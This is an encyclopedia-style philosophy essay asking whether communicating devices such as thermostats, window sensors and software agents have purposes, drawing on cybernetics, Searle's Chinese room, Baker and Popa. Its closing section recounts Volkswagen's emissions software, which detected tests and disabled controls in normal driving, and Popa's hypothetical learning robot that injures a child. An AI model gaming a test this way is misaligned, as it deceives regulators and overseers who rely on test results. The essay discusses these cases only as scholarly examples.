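# Whether communicating artificial devices can be said to have purposes

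## What the question asks and the words it needs

Teleology (from the Greek *telos*, "end") is the study of ends, goals, functions and purposes. Many of its standard examples are living things, but since the 1940s philosophers have also applied it to machines, because people readily describe the behavior of thermostats and homing missiles in the same terms. Communicating artificial devices are machines that send one another messages about current conditions and act on the messages they receive. They can be thermostats, sensors, robots or software agents (programs that act on their inputs without step-by-step human direction). The question is whether we can justifiably say that these devices have purposes, or whether such talk is only shorthand for physical causes and human designs.

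Engineers already describe communicating devices as having goals. Färber, Svetashova and Harth (2021), in *Theories of Meaning for the Internet of Things*, repeat a definition in which networked objects "cooperate with their neighbors to reach common goals", and they treat sensors as a device's perception and motors or light bulbs as its means of action. The definition is useful in engineering whether or not anyone takes "goals" literally, but the philosophical question is whether such devices literally have goals.

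### A window and a boiler

In an example house, a window sensor, a heating controller and a boiler exchange messages over a home network. The household has chosen a set point of 20 °C, the temperature the controller has to maintain. On a cold morning someone opens a window.

Lynx's *Specs* for a typical model of the sensor describe a base that goes on the frame and a magnet that goes on the window, with a 3-volt battery and a short-range radio. When the window swings out, the magnet moves away from the base, and a small switch that the magnet had been holding closed springs open. This changes the voltage in a circuit, and the radio sends a message to the controller.

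A stored value changes there. A log of 28 February 2026 in the Home Assistant forum thread *Z2M* shows what such values look like. It comes from a Bosch radiator valve and lists a heating set point of 21.5, a running state of "idle" and a "window_detection" field set to OFF. The user's home automation then sends a message addressed to that one field. In the house with the boiler, a rule in the controller's program responds to the new value, the controller sends an off command, and the flame goes out.

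An electrician could describe every link in this causal chain as voltages. A switch opens, a radio pulse follows, some bits in a memory flip, a relay opens, and the gas valve shuts.

Most owners would describe the same event by saying that the sensor reported that the window was open and the controller registered it. Product listings use similar words. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Window and Door Sensor*, a standards body's entry for a product certified in 2025, describes the device as detecting whether a door or window is open or closed. A guest who asks why the radiators have gone cold will get a third description, that the heating went off to save heat.

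Calling the voltage a report implies that it can be wrong, because reports, unlike voltages, can be false. Saying that the shut-off happens in order to save heat attributes a purpose to it, at which it can succeed or fail. Philosophers dispute whether these two descriptions state facts about the devices or only about the people around them.

### Four questions in one

"Does the controller have a purpose?" can mean at least four things.

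The question can mean "Is the controller for something?" A thing has an assigned purpose when someone made it or uses it for that purpose. The controller clearly has one, and so does a hammer, which is for driving nails.

The question can also mean whether the controller's behaviour is goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour tends to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances and from different starting points. A hammer does not behave this way. It does not follow a nail that slips, and it does nothing about nails while it hangs on a hook. Tugby makes the same point in *Teleology* (2024) with coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to exhibit goal-directed behaviour of their own. The controller, by contrast, brings the room to 20 °C from 12 °C or from 17 °C (philosophers call this plasticity), and it compensates for a frosty night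 or a room full of guests (persistence). Plasticity and persistence both come in degrees.

By itself, the window rule is a weaker candidate for having a purpose than the temperature control. It fires when a value changes and doesn't check whether the house saved any heat. It even works against the controller's usual goal, since it stops the boiler just as the room begins to cool.

A harder question is whether the controller has a purpose of its own, meaning an end that its behaviour serves and that does not depend on what anyone else wants from it. Much of the philosophical disagreement about devices is over this question. Bees huddle to keep warm, and this serves them whether or not a beekeeper cares. Now suppose the household no longer pays for its gas or minds the waste. Would shutting off the boiler still be good for anything?

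Finally, the question might be whether the controller intends anything. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides action and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes intentions from beliefs, hopes and fears by their role in producing actions. A woman who intends to shut the window before work will get up in time to do it and drop plans that would get in the way. A stored rule that links one value to one command is very different from such an intention, though more elaborate software may differ less. Goal-directed behaviour does not require intention either. Tugby remarks that when scientists explain a part of a system by its function, they do not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

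A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. A bee behaves in goal-directed ways and arguably has ends of its own, although nobody made it for anything. A hammer has an assigned purpose but fails the other tests. Proof that engineers designed the controller to save heat would therefore establish an assigned purpose but leave open whether the controller also has an end of its own.

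### Messages that are about something

The sensor's message seems to be about the window. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define as aboutness. A belief about icebergs has it, and an iceberg does not. The term can mislead here because it sounds like "intention", which is only one of the many states that have intentionality, alongside beliefs, fears and hopes. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a car's fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. The gauge intends nothing, and the window message could likewise be about the window even if nothing in the network intends anything.

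A representation is a state or signal that stands for how things are or should be, and that can be wrong or go unfulfilled. If the glue fails and the magnet drops off a closed window, the same message goes out and the boiler stops, but the message is wrong. A set point of 20 °C is unfulfilled, not wrong, when the room is at 15 °C, because it stands for how the room should be.

Content is what a representation presents as being so, or what it directs its receiver to do. The false alarm still has the content that the window is open, even though there is no open window for it to be about. Speaks illustrates the same point with the name "Zeus", which purports to stand for something but does not. The off command has the second kind of content, since it directs the boiler to turn off. What makes a signal a representation rather than merely one cause among others is disputed, and some thermostats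 show why the question matters. According to the manufacturer Eve, its radiator thermostat shuts the valve for ten minutes whenever the temperature drops rapidly in a room without a window sensor. The heating pauses as it would after a window message, but no device has sent one.

A function is what a part or signal should do, which means it can fail to do it. The sensor's function is to signal that the window has opened. With a flat battery it malfunctions, whereas a brick on the sill, which also sends no signals, does not. If the switch clicks as it opens, the click is an effect of the sensor but not part of its function, even if a cat has learned to respond to it. Tugby requires any adequate theory of functions to make sense of these contrasts. Ordinary complaints rely on them too. The forum user with the Bosch valve complained that it did not return to its earlier set point after the window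 was closed again. The electronics and code presumably did exactly what their state at that moment caused them to do, so the complaint makes sense only if the valve *should* return to the old set point.

Can a piece of plastic on a window frame have states that are about anything? The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena are directed at objects and that no physical phenomenon is. Speaks divides this into two claims, that every mental state has this directedness, or intentionality, and that everything with intentionality is a mental state. The device's message about the window looks like a counterexample to the second claim, as do maps and fuel gauges.

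Defenders of Brentano usually answer by distinguishing two kinds of aboutness. A thing has derived intentionality if it is about something only because minds use or interpret it that way, and original intentionality if its aboutness does not depend on any such use. Brentano's claim then becomes that only minds have original intentionality. The American philosopher John Searle holds a view of this type about language. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as saying that words derive their meaning from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain.

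Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the distinction with a drinks machine built in the United States. It goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter, and if a metal slug of the right size produces that state, the machine has made a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the quarter, the Panamanian coin becomes the correct one and the quarter counts as a slug, even though the electronics have not changed. Only the designers' and users' intentions determine which cases are errors. Similarly, if someone moves the window sensor to a medicine cabinet, the same radio message will be about the cabinet.

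Believers in original intentionality conclude that the machine's state never really meant anything. Dennett and Haugeland find this line of thought persuasive but say it is not really an argument, and they think it more promising to deny that mental representations have original intentionality either. The Routledge Encyclopedia notes in its discussion of Brentano's claim that some philosophers instead look for the basis of intentionality in causal patterns in nature that are not themselves mental. If they succeed, something could have original intentionality without having a mind.

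### Explaining by what something is for

A teleological explanation gives the end for which something happens, not only what brought it about. In *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause: the material of a thing, its form, the source of a change, and the end, or "that for the sake of which". Later writers call the last of these the final cause. His example is a man who walks about in order to be healthy. He adds that drugs and surgical instruments are also for the sake of health, so the scheme included tools from the start. A single "why" can have more than one kind of answer. In another of Aristotle's examples, people went to war because there had been a raid, and also so that they might rule. Similarly, a boiler might stop because the off command arrived, and also to save heat.

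The second answer can seem to contradict physics, because it explains the shut-off by a saving that comes later, as if a later event had produced an earlier one. Garson illustrates the difficulty with the kidney. It has to be part of the body before it can filter blood, so it is unclear how filtering blood can explain why the kidney is there.

A common reply is that a thing can have a purpose it never achieves. Tugby points out that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. Suppose someone shuts the window a second after the boiler stops, and the house saves no heat. The shut-off was still for saving heat, but there was no later saving that could have caused it. Its cause has to lie in the present or the past. It might be the household's wish for lower bills, a rule an installer wrote, a record of earlier shut-offs that saved heat, or the way the controller now responds to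 changes.

Not everyone accepts that this solves the problem. Poreba (2024) argues that the concept of teleology mixes three ideas (purposive action, a principle of reflection, and backward causation) and that backward causation is essential to any version of it within the broadly deterministic framework of modern philosophy and science. If that is right, people who say "to save heat" and mean it literally are committed to backward causation, which they would rather avoid, although they could still use the phrase as shorthand. The knife example does seem to answer the simple version of the worry, in which a future event pulls a present one towards it. But, as Tugby acknowledges, it doesn't explain what it is for a present state to be directed at a result that never comes. Minds raise the same puzzle, since a person can want a two-ton diamond, in Dennett and Haugeland's example, when no such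 diamond exists.

### Five views of what a purpose is

Five positions differ on what a device needs to have purposes. Some of their conclusions about the window and the boiler are compatible, because a claim about what the controller is for can be true alongside a claim about how it behaves. The positions conflict mainly over whether the controller has an end of its own.

- The feedback view finds a purpose wherever signals about the distance from a goal correct a machine's behaviour (negative feedback), so a controller that holds a room at 20 °C has one and the window sensor by itself does not.
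- On the maker view, a device's purposes and the meanings of its messages belong to the people who design and use it, which makes saving heat the household's purpose and the controller a means to it.
- The history view looks to the past: the window signal is for saving heat if selection or learning kept such signals in use because they saved heat.
- The interpretation view relies on the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and it grants the controller a purpose only so far as this predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives, which for so simple a device may not be far.
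- The self-maintenance view, a version of which Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, defend, reserves purposes for systems whose activity keeps them going as the systems they are (a related position reserves them for conscious beings), and it finds none in the sensor, the controller or the boiler.

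## The view that feedback makes a machine purposive

The feedback view came out of wartime engineering. During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943), which Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, argues that one classification of behaviour fits both machines and living things, and that some machines are purposeful in themselves, whatever anyone uses them for. The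 essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and his co-authors consider which outside events change an object (its input) and which changes the object makes in its surroundings (its output), and they ignore the object's internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. This definition includes even a falling brick, so they narrow it in steps.

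The first step is to distinguish active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, perhaps from a store. A thrown stone behaves passively because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because it steers with energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that purpose is plainly real in voluntary action, since someone who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and the muscles follow. This is a reasonable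 claim about people, but whether it carries over to machines is disputed.

Purposeful behaviour then splits according to whether signals from the goal adjust it while it is going on. A frog that snaps at a fly gets no such signals, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. An amoeba following a stimulus and a cat chasing a mouse do get them. The cat also predicts where the mouse will be and runs towards that place.

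Not all machines pass these tests. People design roulette wheels to have no goal. A clock has an assigned purpose and moves in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final position. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but hitting something is not part of how it works, and anyone can fire it at random. But Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", explains the contrast by comparing the torpedo with a hunting rifle. Nobody has to study the deer to explain what the rifle does, because it fires the same way whether or not a deer is there, whereas the torpedo's whole course changes when a target appears.

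Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback, meaning that the object's distance from the goal at each moment governs what it does next. One reason is precision. The other is that teleology had a bad name, mainly because earlier writers had defined it as a cause that comes after its effect. An error signal acts in the present, so the torpedo can be teleological and fully deterministic at once. (They also write that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which fits badly with their own class of purposeful behaviour without it. Presumably they mean that even the frog needs a signal from the fly at some time, if only before it strikes.)

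### A control loop in numbers

Suppose the boiler in the example house can vary its flame, and its ordinary output already replaces the heat that leaks through the walls. The set point is 20 °C. Someone holds the front door open, and this disturbance lowers the room to 17 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the set point and gets an error of 3 °C. Every ten minutes it corrects for a fixed share of the error, *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the first correction adds 1.5 °C and brings the room to 18.5 °C. The second adds 0.75 °C and the third 0.375 °C, which leaves the room at about 19.6 °C. Each new error is (1 − *k*) times the last one, so the corrections shrink as the room approaches 20 °C.

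The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error. If someone wired the controller backwards, so that it cooled a cold room, an error of 3 °C would grow to 4.5 °C and then to 6.75 °C. This is positive feedback, which also makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker.

The size of the correction also matters. With *k* = 2.2, in a system that can cool as well as heat, the room goes from 17 °C to 23.6 °C, 15.7 °C and then 25.2 °C, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots further each time. They compare it to patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. They guess from this likeness that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

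Gary Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, uses the toilet cistern to show what is peculiar about feedback loops. The rising float closes the valve, but the float rises only because the open valve lets water in, so the valve indirectly turns itself off, as people say it does. Each step is an ordinary cause acting in the present, and the cistern differs from a row of falling dominoes only because its causes are arranged in a circle.

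### The exchange with Richard Taylor

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor argues that the definitions are far too broad. He observes that a static object "behaves" by the 1943 definition as long as things around it move. He complains that "correlation" is not defined, and that in ordinary usage any two mutually related things are correlated. He also restates negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object and opposing whatever it is doing.

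His larger worry was that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Every process reaches some final condition. If a wall clock stops at eleven, its hands have reached one, and the definition seems to need something more to rule that out as the clock's goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked with some irritation that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper, but they stood by their position. As Rózsahegyi presents it, the stopped clock has no goal because where its hands come to rest explains nothing about how the clock had been running. The designer's aims are also irrelevant. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, takes from the reply the example of a weapon whose organisation directs it to kill innocent people, contrary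 to its designer's intention. In a milder case, the installer of the heating controller types 25 instead of 20, and the controller holds the room at 25 °C, compensating for every draught, although nobody in the house wants that temperature.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's best-known example is a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It makes very little difference to the man, who should expect the car to turn each time he dodges. But the example supports their view less than it seems to, because the words "with the clear purpose" already assume a purpose before we consider who or what is steering.

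In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted the complaint that he had never said what he took purpose to be, and he now explained it through an agent's beliefs and desires. He understood both broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also noted that agents do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are after. The human driver knows that he is chasing the man before he turns the wheel, and a behavioural analysis does not capture this.

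This disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Taylor has a good case that feedback does not amount to intention, and Rosenblueth and Wiener have a good case that the torpedo differs from the gun in a way that does not depend on the designer's state of mind. Both claims can be true, but Taylor's worry about how to identify the goal remains, because it applies to goal-directed behaviour as much as to intention.

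### Missing targets and rival goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler sharpened that worry in the 1960s. One difficulty he raised is that the 1943 essay defines the goal as a final condition, but also has signals coming from the goal during the behaviour. A final condition comes later than the behaviour, so it cannot send signals during it. Scheffler concludes that the goal can only be the object the machine is heading for. Some of Rosenblueth and Wiener's examples support him. Rózsahegyi reports that they named the source of the sound as the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo, and the light as the goal of a light-seeking machine.

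But if the goal is an object, then a torpedo whose target has already sunk has no goal, and neither does a prospector who digs for gold in a hill that has none. Even when the object exists, naming it is not enough to identify the goal. Rózsahegyi points out that one machine may steer towards a lamp and another away from it, on the same signals from the same lamp. She therefore takes the goal to be a relation between the machine and the object. The phrase "signals from the goal" fits the thermostat worst of all. While the room is at 17 °C, no room at 20 °C exists to send a signal. The thermostat gets its signal from the room at its current temperature, and the target of 20 °C is stored in the controller's memory.

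Systems that never succeed pose a related problem. Tugby explains that theories of this type attribute a goal to a kind of system after observers have seen such systems reach an outcome by various routes and despite various obstacles. These theories therefore have no obvious way to attribute a goal to something that never reaches the outcome, such as the machine that always overshoots its light.

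Scheffler also raises the difficulty that behaviour can fit several goals at once. When a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits the goals of catching a mouse and catching a bird equally well.

The natural repair is to identify the cat's goal by what the cat would do. It would chase a mouse if one appeared, so the mouse is its goal. Scheffler answers that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it was not waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the test misses the cat's actual goal. If the owner would hold out salmon at the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would ignore the mouse, although it had been after the mouse until then.

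One can add "unless something gets in the way", but the list of possible obstacles is endless. And if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the claim means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of anything.

The heating controller can produce the same kind of puzzle. If a hard frost takes an extra 1 °C from the room every ten minutes and *k* stays at 0.5, the error settles at 2 °C, where the 1 °C correction exactly cancels the extra loss. The room stays at 18 °C and returns to 18 °C after a small draught, so someone who watched only the thermometer would say that the goal was 18 °C, not 20 °C. Tugby takes a similar example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey means to kill but regularly only wounds, so wounding looks like its aim.

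The stored 20 is an obvious candidate for what determines the controller's goal, and some philosophers hold that an internal representation of a goal does determine what the goal is. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally have such representations, and an old dial thermostat has no stored number, only a metal strip and a screw. Appealing to a stored number also abandons the original plan of identifying goals from outwardly observable behaviour.

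### Persistence, plasticity and outer fields

Other writers stopped appealing to signals from the goal and looked for a more general pattern. They used two conditions, drawn mainly from Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Ernest Nagel (1961): plasticity (reaching an outcome from different starting points) and persistence (compensating for disturbances). In Tugby's formulation, reaching the outcome by alternative causal paths also counts as plasticity, and a persistent system need only cope with disturbances within a certain range. The conditions were attractive because both can be stated without mentioning a purpose. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) reports that most philosophers who had dealt with the subject wanted to replace teleological terms with non-teleological ones.

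A marble in a bowl is a problem for accounts that define purpose by plasticity and persistence. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge, so it seems to have both properties. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it at their first step, because its behaviour is passive. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that whatever compensates for a change be independent of that change. The marble fails this test because its position on the side of the bowl physically determines the force that pulls it back. But a cold room is physically compatible with a lit or unlit boiler, and only the controller connects the room's temperature to the boiler. Nagel's requirement seems the right kind of answer, since it identifies what an engineer adds when she fits a thermostat.

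The thermostat meets both conditions, plasticity and persistence. A torpedo whose target has sunk is a harder case, because it runs on and its path shows neither plasticity nor persistence towards a ship. A defender of the view has to say that it would have turned if a ship had been there, which raises the problem of the cat and the cream again. A sound-seeking torpedo would also turn towards a decoy that made the right noise. The navy would call that a mistake, but nothing in the torpedo's behaviour shows whether its goal was to reach ships or sources of noise.

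A more recent proposal explains goal-directedness by something outside the machine. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that all seemingly goal-directed systems, including thermostats and torpedoes, consist of an entity that moves within a larger structure. He and Gunnar Babcock later developed this idea into field theory, which holds that an outer field directs the entity and puts it back on course wherever it strays. Because the field exists while the entity is moving, the theory does not require future events to cause present behavior. The theory also gives internal mechanisms a role. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a dung beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts, and acknowledges that the beetle could not do so without its eyes, nerves and motor controls.

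This account handles the sunken target easily, because the sound field has gone and nothing directs the torpedo towards a ship any more. The prospector is harder to explain, since gold that is not there cannot surround him with a field, and the theory would have to find a field of another kind. The marble seems to qualify as goal-directed, because a bowl is a clear example of a containing structure. That may be tolerable if goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, do treat persistence and plasticity as things to measure. The surrounding air could serve as the thermostat's field, but it does not explain why the room settles at 20 °C and not at 23 °C, which depends on a setting inside the controller.

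### Messages in the loop

In the example house, the temperature reading might reach the controller as a voltage along a wire or as a message by radio. On the feedback view, this makes no difference in principle. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and early cybernetician, described the problem as one of signals in closed paths, with information rather than energy going round the circuit. Either the voltage or the message closes the loop if the error alters it and it in turn alters the correction.

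Timing can make a practical difference. With *k* = 1.2, and again a system that can cool, fresh readings give errors of 3, −0.6 and 0.12 °C, and the room settles quickly. If each reading arrives ten minutes late, the controller at first does nothing and then keeps correcting errors that have already changed. The room climbs past 24 °C, falls to about 14 °C, and the swings keep growing. A slow wire would have the same effect, so the problem is the delay, not the fact that the signal is a message.

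The window message does not close a feedback loop, because stopping the boiler does nothing to the window. The case for saying that the sensor by itself has a goal is even weaker. It runs on its own battery, so its behaviour is active, but it receives no signal about its distance from a final condition and makes no correction if the boiler stays on. In this respect it is more like the clock than the torpedo. The same is true of a thermometer that only sends readings to a display. If the thermometer is connected to the controller, it becomes part of a goal-directed system, although nothing inside it has changed. Ranulph Glanville similarly remarks in *The purpose of cybernetics* that the word "thermostat" properly applies to the whole system, though people often use it for one part.

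Many radio protocols make a sender repeat a message until it receives an acknowledgement. A window sensor that works this way has a small feedback loop of its own, so under the feedback view it should count as having the small goal of getting its message delivered, but not the goal of saving heat.

These goals may not be the device's own purposes. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to cybernetics that a feedback machine has no concern of its own in the result. The mistyped set point shows that the controller's goal can differ from what everyone in the house wants. But a person still typed the 25, and Rózsahegyi argues that nobody can explain why an artificial device has its particular goal without referring to human aims.

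## The view that a device's purposes belong to its makers and users

The maker view starts from that typed number. Someone chose the 20 °C, an engineer wrote the rule about the window, and a company built the sensor because households wanted to save gas. Anyone who knows this can say what each device is for and when it fails, and defenders of the view think the devices have no further purpose of their own. They don't see the mistyped 25 as a problem either, since they regard the controller as a tool carrying out a wrong instruction, like an alarm clock that rings at four in the morning because its owner set it wrong.

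The view also explains how the window sensor gets a new purpose when someone moves it to the medicine cabinet. If its circuits alone determined its purpose, moving it could not change what it was for.

### Original, derived and "as if"

Much of the theory behind this view comes from John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he describes tools as extensions of our purposes, and thinks this is why people find it natural to say that a door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. He regards such remarks as metaphors that prove nothing about doors or thermostats.

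In later work Searle distinguished three cases. A woman's thought that the window is open has original intentionality, which he calls "intrinsic". The note saying "window open" that she leaves for her husband has derived intentionality. If she says that the draught is looking for gaps in the frame, she is speaking of "as if" intentionality, which is not intentionality at all. The draught moves a little as if it were searching, and nobody would take her literally.

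This puts ordinary talk about the example house into two classes. The engineers who designed the radio protocol gave one code the meaning "open", so the message has derived intentionality and literally means that the window is open. But nobody gave the controller a belief, and to say that it thinks the window is open, or wants the room at 20 °C, is "as if" talk, like the remark about the draught. Defenders of the maker view can therefore accept that messages have meanings, though they deny that the messages mean anything to the devices.

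### The Chinese room

Searle's main argument for this denial has three premises. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, numbers them roughly as follows:

1. Computer programs are formal, which means that they deal with symbols only by their shapes (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents, so that thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is sufficient for it.

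The conclusion is that a program by itself is neither a mind nor sufficient for one. Most of the dispute is about the claim that syntax is not sufficient for meaning. The lecture notes treat this claim as a logical truth, since the same symbols and rules allow endless interpretations. For example, a bit that flips from 0 to 1 could stand for an open window, a closed window or the start of the weekend.

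Searle supports the claim with a thought experiment in which he is locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. The setup is modeled on a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which could answer whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. After a while Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He has everything the program could give a computer, so the program cannot be what produces understanding.

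A common objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Another objection is that a computer would understand if it sat inside a robot with a camera and motors. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and keeps matching symbols by their shapes.

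The robot case extends to two devices that exchange symbols. Suppose one clerk sits inside the window sensor and another inside the heating controller. When a lamp lights up in the first clerk's booth, he follows his rule book and sends out a slip with a symbol on it. The second clerk looks up the symbol in her own rule book and pulls a lever. This stops the boiler, but neither clerk knows that a window or a boiler is involved. If she sends back another symbol as an acknowledgement, they still learn nothing about windows. On Searle's argument, two devices that exchange symbols understand no more than one device does alone, and the meaning of the exchange belongs to the people who wrote the rule books.

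This is a good argument against the claim that the program makes the controller understand, but it is less clear that it settles what the message is about. The clerks' ignorance shows that nobody inside the devices knows about the window, but nobody inside a fuel gauge knows about petrol either, and the gauge still seems to be about the petrol. Searle remarks that anyone who makes the robot objection tacitly concedes that symbols and rules are not enough, because the objection adds causal relations with the outside world, and he denies that these relations help. Someone who thinks the link from window to message gives the message its content will reply that the clerks are in the wrong place to see the link.

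Searle allows that an artefact could have a mind if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of a brain, and he leaves it to scientists to find out which materials could duplicate them.

### Baker on why computers cannot act

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act. According to Berkich's *Machine Intentions* (2018), she reasons that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective that nothing else can replace. Machines lack this perspective, so they are not agents. Berkich adds that Baker needs to say that machines *necessarily* lack it, since she wants to show that they can't act, not merely that they don't act yet.

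Baker adopted the idea that intending to do A means thinking "I shall do A" and endorsing that thought. No name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus can sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius because he doesn't know that he is the killer. A heating controller may store the lines "device 4 shuts off the boiler" and "this unit is device 4". Baker would presumably count both as third-person information, and she held that no amount of such information compels a shift to first-person knowledge.

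She concluded from this that a computer cannot lie, because lying requires an intent to deceive, and that it cannot make assertions, ask questions or promise anything, because these are also intentional actions. On this view, the window sensor sends a signal that people can use, but it does not tell anyone anything.

Berkich replies that Baker asks too much of intentions, even in people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before he climbed would not have time to escape the tiger. Berkich prefers an account by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone does A with the intention of doing B if she favours doing B and believes that by doing A she will do B, and if this attitude and belief cause her to do A in the right way. (The last condition excludes cases where she does B by luck. For example, a man who hopes to reach England boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound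 for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. His wish and belief led him to board, but he reaches England by accident.) On Berkich's reading, the belief only has to represent the agent, which doesn't require the agent to be conscious of itself. Baker later moved in this direction. She allowed that a dog has a rudimentary first-person perspective because it digs where it buried its bone, even though it has no concept of itself.

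Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. Baker treats a program like the notched disk in a wind-up toy car, where each notch fixes a turn in advance. But a machine can collect information its programmer never had, learn by trial and error, or run code produced by repeated mutation and culling. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes around obstacles.

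Berkich seems to have the better case on the need for an "I", and the example of the dog makes it hard to reject. The rovers are weaker support. He calls what they do intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and grants that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes. A defender of the maker view can also point out that the rovers chose only the route.

### Who sets the goals

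The philosopher Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, bases her position on this distinction between pursuing a goal and setting it. She accepts that some AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, which requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings, do something by itself, and do it according to a goal or norm. But people set the goals, and any sub-goals a system sets to deal with particular difficulties serve the goals that people wrote into its design.

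She uses "constitutive" to mean that human goals are part of what the system's agency consists in, and not just part of how someone built it. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. The workings of the software alone do not explain this; one also has to know that the designers wanted vulnerable people to seek help. Similarly, the window rule looks perverse in a heating system until one knows that somebody wanted to save gas.

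Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction have a biological basis even if the animals cannot represent them. She argues that if scientists designed artificial life forms to reproduce because that was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, their reproduction would still serve the scientists' project.

Popa argues that human goals determine whether a machine's behaviour succeeds or fails, even when the machine learned that behaviour and no designer foresaw it. If a rover learns a better way of exploring but falls into a hole, it has failed at what people sent it to do. If a toy robot learns to race round the flat and injures a child, it may have met the goal of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that nobody had to state.

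This is persuasive about machines that people continue to use. Popa's inference that a goal belongs to whoever set it seems less secure. Children get many of their goals from their parents, and those goals become the children's own. Popa needs some difference between children and machines besides where their goals came from. Her contrast between machines and biological organisms suggests one, but she doesn't fully explain why it should matter.

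### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that used sensors to detect emissions tests. The software switched on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and switched it off in normal driving, possibly to save fuel or improve performance. With the equipment off, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Someone who saw only this behaviour could easily describe the software as a cheat.

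In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) use the Volkswagen case to distinguish causal agency from intentional agency. The software had causal agency because it made a difference to what happened. Only the people at Volkswagen had intentional agency, which belongs to beings whose intentions start the chain of causes. According to the company's top managers, the engineers realised that the engines would not meet the standards without more investment, and added the software on their own because they were afraid to report bad news. On this account, the purpose of deceiving the regulators belonged to the engineers. Johnson and Verdicchio add that the managers had set the goals the engineers could not reach and created the culture that made them afraid to say so.

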